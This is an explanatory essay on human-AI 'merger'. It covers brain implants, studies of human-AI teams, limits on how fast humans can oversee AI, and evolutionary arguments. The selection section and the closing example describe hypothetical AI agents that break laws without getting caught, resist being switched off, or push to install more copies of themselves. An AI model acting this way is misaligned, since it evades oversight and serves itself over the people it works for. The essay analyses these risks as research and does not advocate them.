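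On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a trial for people with ALS. Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence a company needs to ask for permission to sell a device. LINK will test whether the implant makes people more independent in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that Neuralink has more than 30 participants in total and that the implant is still experimental. One participant, Billy, who is paralysed in all four limbs, recently used his implant to drive cars and fly aircraft in the video game Grand Theft Auto VI.

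### Rival implants in the United States and China

Neuralink's competitors mostly accept a weaker signal in return for less damage to the brain. Synchron passes a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck until it sits beside the motor cortex. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, and in 2025 the FDA cleared it for up to 30 days of use.

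Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts its electrodes into the brain. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second on a test the company designed. That figure describes how fast the device can carry information, and no patient has communicated at close to that speed.

In March 2026, China approved the first brain-computer implant for general sale to patients. The device, NEO, comes from Neuracle Technology and Tsinghua University. It has only eight sensors, which rest on the brain's tough outer covering (Arora, 2026, *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink*). It detects when someone with a spinal injury wants to grasp something and inflates a glove that closes their hand. According to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, all 36 people who received it in trials improved their grasp to some degree. One patient, Dong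 Hui, could hold a pen and write his name again nearly a year after the operation.

Another Chinese company, NeuroXess, places flexible electrodes beneath that covering. Qi (2026) reports in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* that regulators accepted the company's device for accelerated review in July.

The first device to reach the market had less than one per cent as many electrodes as Neuralink's. Regulators judge an implant by its benefits and risks to the patient, and neither depends much on bandwidth. Companies may therefore do well for years by selling safe, slow devices that bring merger hardly any closer.

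### Interfaces without surgery

Altman has said he would not put an implant in his head, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Merge Labs, which he co-founded, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the company's plan to combine ultrasound with "molecular reporters", proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for electrodes. It can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but a cube of cortex that size still contains a few dozen neurons.

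The ultrasound part has some support from experiments on people. Ultrasound can show changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. In 2024 Claire Rabut and colleagues, including the Merge co-founders Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, scanned a man who had part of his skull replaced with plastic. About 85 per cent of the time, they could tell whether he was resting or playing a simple video game. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, and bone blocks much of the sound.

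The proteins, which are still only planned, are meant to provide a faster and clearer signal. Merge would probably have to deliver them by gene therapy, which would add genes to the user's neurons. Core Memory reports that no existing therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a sufficient dose for an adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first version of the scanner might also have to sit inside the skull. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work "will probably take many years".

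Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, also uses ultrasound. Its first study, which opened in October 2026, accepts healthy adults as well as people with certain skull implants. Participants do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. Testing a scanner on healthy people is much easier to justify than operating on them.

Subsense's plan is much closer to Kurzweil's nanobots, and Kurzweil joined the company as an adviser in September 2026. Users would inhale magnetic particles through the nose, and coils in a cap would use the particles to read from neurons or stimulate them. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it displayed did not work. Subsense has not shown any results in people, and it would first have to prove that the particles reach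 the right places and do no harm there.

### Ten bits a second

Even if one of these companies builds a perfect connection, the person using it might have little to send. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. For example, a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute makes about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities, including memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much.

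By the same calculation, Willett's participant produced about 5 bits a second at 62 words a minute, compared with about 13 bits a second in ordinary conversation. An implant can therefore greatly help people who cannot speak, but it offers very little to everyone else. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may get past this limit.

The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system's neurons, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their comment. Paradromics makes a similar point with a calculation. Describing a body with 14 joint groups, 10 positions for each and 10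 updates a second takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

That is the information needed to describe any possible sequence of postures, and real movements are far more predictable. Still, the objection is right about movement, and a link to an extra robotic arm might use much more than 10 bits a second. The objection gives weaker support to merger as a defence against AI, because that kind of merger is supposed to help people think and decide. Sauerbrei himself called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

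The figure also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known*, a 2025 comparison of human speech and animal communication, cites about 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 for speech measured by its words. Counting sounds could make the limit three or four times higher, but an AI exchanges data millions of times faster.

A more promising objection for supporters of merger is that thoughts might run faster than behaviour. Every estimate comes from what people do with their hands, voices and bodies, so a rapid stream of plans inside the brain could go unmeasured. Jiang calls this an open question but doubts that the stream is much faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed. Meister adds that people seem unable to pursue many thoughts at once. If they could have 1,000 in parallel, the gap would be much smaller.

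A low communication rate does not by itself leave people powerless. Telling an AI to stop takes one bit, and 10 bits are enough to pick one plan from about 1,000. Hardly anyone could compare 1,000 serious plans in a year, so a supervisor's understanding will usually limit their control of an AI long before bandwidth does.

### Neurons and AI on different schedules

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011) that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Most of those recordings were from animals. The two best-known human implants, Nagle's in 2004 with 96 electrodes and Arbaugh's in 2024 with 1,024, suggest a slightly faster rate, with the number of electrodes doubling every 5.9 years.

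If engineers can record 1,000 neurons in 2026 and the number doubles every 7.4 years, they will reach a million around 2100 and all 86 billion neurons in the brain around 2221.

AI has improved much faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would double nearly 13 times, a more than 6,000-fold increase, in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double once.

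Neuron counts and task lengths measure very different things, and merger might not need every neuron. A new method could also break the trend. Researchers have used light to record about a million neurons at once in mice, though only by altering the animals' genes and replacing part of the skull with glass. But interfaces would need an enormous breakthrough soon to catch up with AI.

### What merger would still need

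Restoring a lost ability is a much easier goal than giving a healthy person a new one. A merger of the kind Musk described would need at least six things that no device provides:

1. A benefit for people whose hands and voices work. The fastest implants roughly match a mouse, which costs a few dollars.
2. Access to ideas. Existing devices mostly decode attempted movements, including those of speech, from one or two small areas of the brain.
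3. A way for the user to approve what the device reads. A decoder may pick up a word that someone considered and rejected, or an emotion they would rather hide. Jiang argues that a message counts as theirs only if they recognise and confirm it. That takes time, so the better a device becomes at reading unspoken thoughts, the more this step will hold it back.
4. A return channel for ideas. Without one, the AI's answers have to come through the eyes and ears, as they do now.
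5. Decades of support. Developers replace AI models every few months, but nobody wants brain surgery that often. When the company Second Sight ran into financial trouble and dropped its artificial retina around 2020, it left more than 350 people with implants that it no longer supported.
6. Enormous scale. Musk wants billions of people to take part. Giving implants to just one billion in ten years would take about 274,000 operations a day.

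Even then, the merged person's wishes would still have to direct the AI, which a better connection does not guarantee.

The medical route to brain implants for healthy people has barely begun. Neuralink's first trial, PRIME, admits only people with paralysis in all four limbs and excludes anyone with a history of seizures, according to Mint's *Neuralink launches brain-computer interface trial for people with paralysis*. If the implant, LINK, succeeds, the company can apply to sell it to patients like those in the trial. American doctors could then legally offer it to other people, but Neuralink could not advertise it for that use.

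To sell it as an enhancement, the company would need new trials in healthy people, and an ethics committee would have to accept the risk of bleeding and infection for those volunteers. This is possible, since the FDA has approved breast implants and lasers for correcting eyesight, but those devices do not go into the brain. Chinese regulators are still working out the rules, and published principles for classifying brain-computer interfaces only in June 2026.

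UNIAN reports that Neuralink plans to begin implanting healthy people by 2030. PRIME's main phase lasts 18 months, followed by five years of monitoring. If a study of healthy volunteers began in 2030 on the same schedule, its main phase would end in 2031 and its monitoring in 2036. Musk now expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about 2031.

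## 1998 to 2026: What a person adds to a machine partner

Even if implants for healthy people arrived in time, merging would keep people competitive only if a person and an AI together did better than the AI alone. Researchers can test this without implants, because people have worked with machines through screens for decades. Chess players have done so for longer than most, and they keep exact scores.

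### Chess with a computer partner

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player used a PC running a chess program. Kasparov recalled in The New York Review of Books that the computer caught tactical blunders and left the players free to think about strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

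In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. Human-machine teams did better than the strongest machines playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player using a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. By the usual rating formula, an unaided player that far behind would score about 3 points in 1,000 games. Kasparov thought they won because they were better at directing their programs.

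*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, suggests that people were helping at that time. Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by programs playing alone, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the move that program rated highest. But they took slightly less than half of the top places when he ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes.

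The advantage did not last. In 2017 a program playing alone won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best team with a human member came third. That December, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that had learned chess in less than a day, had beaten one of the strongest existing programs. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017) concluded that people now added "absolutely nothing" to chess teams. AlphaZero's match was between two machines, so it did not test that claim directly. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted at length in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), thought that human-machine teams had been useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

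More recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use computers. In the world championship final that ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten were wins only because one player had died, and the ten people who benefited shared the title. A year later, 54 per cent of the games in the next final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). If some players still added much to their programs, we would expect them to win occasionally. But the programs may already play well enough to draw against anything, in which case no partner, however good, could help a player win.

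A reader of avturchin's post doubted that games with fixed rules and no hidden information reveal much about other work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while people still seemed useful. Both points are fair and are a good reason to look at other tasks.

### What 106 experiments found

The largest early comparison is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, from 2020 to mid-2023, that measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The tasks included spotting fake reviews and classifying images.

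They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A *g* of −0.23 would put the average team at about the 41st percentile of its better member's results, if those results follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
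| The same, when creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people a good deal, but on average the stronger partner alone would have done better than the two together. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 results and may be due to chance.

The last two rows of the table matter most for merger. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI again got 73, and the two together got 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't. Those who want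 to merge as a defence against superintelligence expect to be worse than the machine at almost every task, as people were with the hotel reviews.

These experiments may underrate teams. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the job between the partners in advance, and their average result was positive, though again this may be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found that few experiments told people whether their answers had been right. Teams seemed to do better with this feedback, which is plausible because people could use it to learn when to trust their partner.

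However, the loss has reappeared with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of their better member by 0.35. Teams that divided the work did better, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the results included a score for the AI alone. Without that score, a result can show that AI helped people, but not that people added anything to the AI.

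### Patients, forecasters and programmers

In medicine, a person using a language model can do much worse than the model alone. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Many of the people using a model left out important symptoms or did not take up its correct suggestions.

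A doctor's training adds less to a machine partner than one might hope. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The test used written cases, which are easier for a language model than dealing with a frightened patient.

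A weaker partner can still improve a forecast. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, an average of squared errors in which lower is better. Crowds of human forecasters scored 0.149 and an AI system scored 0.179, but a weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.146. The machine was the weaker partner here, but a weaker human could help a stronger machine in the same way.

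The benefit of combining a person's estimates with a machine's shrinks as the gap in their accuracy grows. Suppose the machine's estimates are typically off by 1 unit and the person's by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The best possible weighted average gives the person a weight of about 1 per cent, which reduces the typical error from 1 to 0.995. Weighting the two equally raises it to about 5. In theory the person can always add something, but giving them even slightly too much weight makes the result worse than the machine's estimate alone.

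Programmers can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now badly out of date, and METR did not measure what the AI could have done alone. Still, the result shows that a team's own impression of its performance is poor evidence.

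### Catching the machine's mistakes

If an AI is better overall, a person helps most by catching the cases it gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for such cases in 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions they used to test teams, GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 68.9 per cent correctly, and the majority answer of a few ordinary people was correct on 49.9 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it could have raised the score to almost 78 per cent.

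The real referee was a program that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was. It reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of less than half a percentage point, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People also saw the AI's two most likely answers to the questions that were hardest for the AI. Their accuracy on these rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7, mostly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at noticing when it was wrong.

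*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for improvement on 3,957 safety-related questions. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of them. A method that always picked the right answer when either partner had it would have gained more from pairing an AI with people than from pairing two leading AI models. This is good evidence that people and machines make different mistakes, but none of the methods in the study consistently used that difference to produce better answers.

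Mistakes also become harder to catch as they become rarer. If an AI gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and a checker wrongly overrules only 1 per cent of its correct answers, then for every 1,000 answers the checker fixes at most one error and introduces about ten.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the same problem. In its model, a team can beat both its members only when the AI is good enough to help but not so good that the person should step aside. This range of AI ability narrows as the person and the AI come to rely on the same information. The model leaves out teams that divide the work, but it fits the history of chess well.

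### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies heavily on AI may become worse at supervising it, and some of the harm is immediate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study the paper cites, recruiters with a very good AI read job applications less carefully and made poorer choices than recruiters with a deliberately worse one.

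Longer use may erode the underlying skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent a few months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

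Randomised experiments have found that AI can also hinder people from learning a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. The students solved far more practice problems, but in a later exam without the chatbot they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI help scored 50 per cent on a test of it, against 67 per cent for those who worked without AI.

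The success of the hint-giving version shows that skill loss depends on how people use AI. But hints are slower than answers, so a firm in a hurry has little reason to choose them.

### The speed limit

Even a person who never makes a mistake takes time. Suppose that a share *h* of some work must pass through a person, who works at the old speed, while a machine does the rest *k* times faster. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes *h* for the person and (1 − *h*)/*k* for the machine. The overall gain in speed is therefore

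1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about programs that engineers can only partly speed up. With *h* = 5 per cent and *k* = 100, the gain is about 17. A job that took 100 hours now takes just under six, and the person accounts for five of them. However fast the machine becomes, the gain can never exceed 20.

| Share that passes through a person | Gain if the machine is 100 times faster | Gain if it is 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
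|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | 10,000 | None |

The table is evidence against merger as a defence. A rival AI that needs nobody's approval would be about six times faster than the team with a 5 per cent human share if machines were 100 times faster than people, and about 500 times faster if machines were 10,000 times faster.

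A team could let the machine start other projects while it waits, but each project would still need five hours of somebody's time, so one person could finish at most 20 in the 100 hours that a single project used to take. Hiring more people would help, though a rival could also buy more computers. The only lasting remedy is to reduce the time each project needs from a person, for example by having them approve a whole plan instead of each step, which gives them less control over the details.

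But the rival may have slow steps too. If 10 per cent of the work consists of experiments that nobody can speed up, the rival's gain at *k* = 100 drops from 100 to about 9, while the team's drops from 17 to about 6. The team is then only about a third slower. People are therefore much less of a handicap in drug testing or building power stations than in writing software or trading shares, until somebody finds a way to avoid the slow experiments.

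### Would a deeper link help?

A brain implant could shorten only part of the person's five hours. If the person spends one hour reading and typing, a perfect link would raise the gain from about 17 to 20. The other four hours are spent understanding and deciding, which a faster connection would not speed up.

A link might also help the team choose between its members' answers if it could detect a doubt that the person had not put into words. But participants in the experiment by Xu and colleagues rated their own confidence, and using those ratings barely improved the results.

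A deeper link could also make teams worse. People are useful to a stronger AI mainly because they make different mistakes, so their second opinion is worth less as their thinking becomes more like the AI's. Musk hopes that merged people will experience the AI's ideas as their own, but then they wouldn't notice that an idea came from the AI, which is the most obvious sign that it needs checking.

### Goals, responsibility and rights

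The best reply is that people can stay on the team without adding any skill. Chess programs play far better than their owners, but the owners decide whether to play. Millions of retired people live on shares in companies they could not run, because the law makes them owners. According to the 2024 meta-analysis, law, ethics or safety can also rule out full automation, in which case it makes sense to ask only whether a person does better with AI than alone.

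People can also take responsibility for decisions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that people often remain accountable for the final decision when AI advises them. A court can fine a doctor or send a company director to prison, but it is unclear what punishing a program would mean. This is a good reason to require a human signature, though the person signing may not understand the decision. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping people in the loop only "ceremonially". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control.

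A human role can survive competition if somebody enforces it. A phone can now beat the world chess champion, but people still play for titles and prize money because organisers ban computer help in ordinary tournaments, websites use software to detect it, and spectators want to watch people. Governments could similarly reserve some decisions, such as criminal verdicts, for people. The rule would apply to every court in the country, so none could gain by breaking it.

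Such a rule is much harder to enforce between countries, especially in wartime. An army whose machines were 100 times faster than people could triple its speed by cutting the human share of the work from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and no referee could disqualify it. Firms could also technically comply by having someone approve hundreds of decisions an hour without reading them. A human role is therefore most secure where outsiders can check that a person really decided and competitors can't escape the rule by moving abroad.

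Shareholders and jurors don't need implants to have these rights, so anyone who hopes to stay in charge through those rights has more reason to protect the law than to merge with a machine.

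## 2023 to 2026: Could humans and AI become one evolving unit?

A law that reserves some decisions for people will last only if the countries and companies that obey it can compete with those that don't. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will erode such protections. Some evolutionary biologists have described another possibility, in which people and AI become one evolutionary individual. Such a unit varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so natural selection acts on the whole unit. People and AI would then not be separate populations competing with each other.

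### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet them all:

1. Variation. AI agents differ in their goals, their knowledge and how well they plan.
2. Retention. New versions resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt or imitate whatever worked.
3. Differential fitness. Some versions spread more widely than others.

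Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose one agent is easy to switch off, while another has become part of a company's daily operations. People will switch off the first more often, and the second will spread. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at the expense of people. A system can have them without any selfish intention, as a cuckoo does when it lays its egg in another bird's nest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and applies the word even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

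Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. When people turned wolves into dogs, friendliness was one of the traits that spread. As long as customers choose which AI systems to use, being useful is a great advantage. Hendrycks agrees, but points out that merely seeming useful is an advantage too. His argument is therefore strongest where customers can't judge an AI's work, or where someone else suffers the harm, as with the agent that breaks the law without getting caught.

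Hendrycks also gives the historical example of Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect. Learned networks replaced such programs because they performed better, although nobody could fully explain the networks' decisions. This shows that developers will give up a safety property to get better performance, though it isn't selfishness in his sense.

### The reply from mutualism

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Noema, 2023) replies that stories of competition between species misrepresent evolution. Natural selection often produces mutualism, in which both species benefit, as with Licklider's fig tree and its insect. More intelligent species also do not always win. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

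According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these things. AI depends on people for electricity and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligent AI would presumably want to preserve people. They concede this might change if machines took over every step from mining to building data centres, but they expect that to take a long time and give people many chances to intervene.

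They are right that intelligence alone does not decide which species survives, which further weakens the comparison with gorillas. But the oxygen example is not very reassuring, because people depend on plants and have still cleared about a third of the world's forests. Mutualism can also end when one partner finds a substitute. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell because farmers bought tractors and stopped breeding them, not because anyone hunted them or competed with them for food. People control their own reproduction, so their numbers would not fall in the same way, but they could lose their bargaining power just as quickly.

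### Self-copying programs

Agüera y Arcas goes further in *What Is Intelligence?*, arguing that the largest steps in evolution came from mergers. Part of his evidence is an experiment that he and his colleagues described in *Computational Life* (2024):

1. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of random data. Each string was 64 bytes long, and the computer could run it as a program in a very simple language.
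2. The computer picked two strings at random, joined them end to end and ran the result. The joined program could rewrite any part of itself, including its own instructions.
3. The computer separated the two halves, put them back and repeated the process with other pairs.

At first almost nothing happened, because random programs rarely do anything. But in about 40 per cent of runs, a program that could copy itself appeared within 16,000 rounds and soon filled most of the memory. Such programs appeared even when the researchers switched off random changes to the data. Agüera y Arcas concludes that they arose through merging, as fragments able to copy a byte or two combined into longer programs that could copy more.

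The experiment is good evidence that complexity can grow by combination, but much weaker evidence that merging is safe for those involved. A successful program copied itself over whatever string the computer paired it with. The fragments inside the program spread, while nearly everything else was overwritten. Anyone who uses the experiment as a model for humans and AI still has to explain why humans would be among the fragments that spread.

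### How two microbes became one cell

Roughly two billion years ago, a microbe called an archaeon merged with a bacterium that came to live inside it. Their descendants are the complex cells that make up every animal, plant and fungus. The archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies usable energy.

Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. Other examples are the origin of bodies from single cells and of insect colonies from solitary insects. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once a transition is complete, the original units can reproduce only as part of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each unit. The change can be gradual. *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* describes microbes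 that live inside fungi and come to depend on their host's chemistry. The microbes then lose genes, and their genetic material may eventually become integrated with the host's.

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that people and AI might go through a transition of this kind. In their paper *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the opening of which is reprinted in Bownds (2025), they imagine an AI that has spread through the world's institutions, learns from people and in turn influences them. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises a version in which people would provide reproduction and energy, while the AI served as the centre for information.

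But the single worldwide AI they imagine does not reproduce, and neither does its combination with humanity, whereas a cell passes on its mitochondria when it divides.

### Three routes to a human-AI individual

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, tries to solve this problem. He uses "autogenic" for a transition in which the new partner arises inside an existing lineage instead of joining it from outside. Most things a lineage produces, such as tools and languages, remain dependent on it, but a few become independent. The facial tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one animal's cells and now evolve as a separate population. AI also came from within a lineage, and Rainey asks what would have to happen for it to become part of human inheritance instead of evolving separately.

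| Route | What reproduces | What the next generation inherits | Is the combination an evolutionary individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | People only | Human genes, in a world that the AI has shaped | No, though selection may favour people who fit in with the AI |
| Self-copying AI | People and AI separately | Each line's own traits | Possibly, if the two lines become reliably linked |
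| AI that parents pass to children | Each person together with an AI | Genes and an AI shaped by the parents | Yes, if the rule of inheritance holds |

The last route needs little technology. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers a law that would require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Families already do something similar when they hand down phones with the apps still on them. Rainey does not recommend the law, and he warns that a government or religious group could use it to steer what people believe.

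Humans reproduce slowly, which is a serious difficulty for this route. A human generation lasts about 25 years, and few parents would give a child an AI that was decades out of date. They would install the latest model and transfer the family's data, so the child would inherit only the data from the parents, and the rest of the AI would come from a company.

Rainey also mentions that selection could act faster on combinations of companies and AI. Companies vary and compete, but they do not normally produce new companies that resemble them. If a company stored its knowledge, routines and training methods in an AI, somebody could copy the AI, recruit new staff and found a very similar company. This route seems more likely than inheritance by children, because founding a company can take weeks. But the staff would be replaceable, and Rainey expects such companies to keep those who comply with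 the AI's routines.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out conditions for a transition and does not predict that one will happen. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology announced a November 2026 workshop on the subject in Plön, Germany, but no results appear to be public yet. Other researchers doubt that the theory applies to societies at all. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human history may include major transitions without new evolutionary individuals. Rainey partly agrees, since societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives.

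### Selection within and between partnerships

Even if human-AI partnerships reproduced, selection between them might not be the strongest force. Rainey describes an experiment in which researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into each of 60 wells. The green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the bacterial communities from 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, both colours survived, because selection between communities overcame green's advantage within each one.

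The result can also go the other way. Suppose that Ann and Ben each run a business with 100 AI agents. Loyal agents put all their effort into the business, while pushy agents put some of it into getting more copies of themselves installed. At the start, 80 of Ann's agents are loyal, but only 20 of Ben's are. Businesses with more loyal agents grow faster, so each loyal agent leaves 1.8 copies in Ann's business and 1.2 in Ben's. A pushy agent leaves *k* times as many copies as a loyal agent in the same business. Afterwards there are

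80 × 1.8 + 20 × 1.2 = 168 loyal agents

and

(20 × 1.8 + 80 × 1.2) × *k* = 132*k* pushy ones.

| Share of agents that are loyal | At the start | Afterwards, if *k* = 1.2 | Afterwards, if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's business | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Ben's business | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Both together | 50% | 51% | 46% |

Loyalty declines within both businesses in either case. When *k* is 1.2, loyalty still becomes slightly more common overall, because Ann's business grows so much more than Ben's. When *k* is above about 1.27, selection within the businesses outweighs selection between them.

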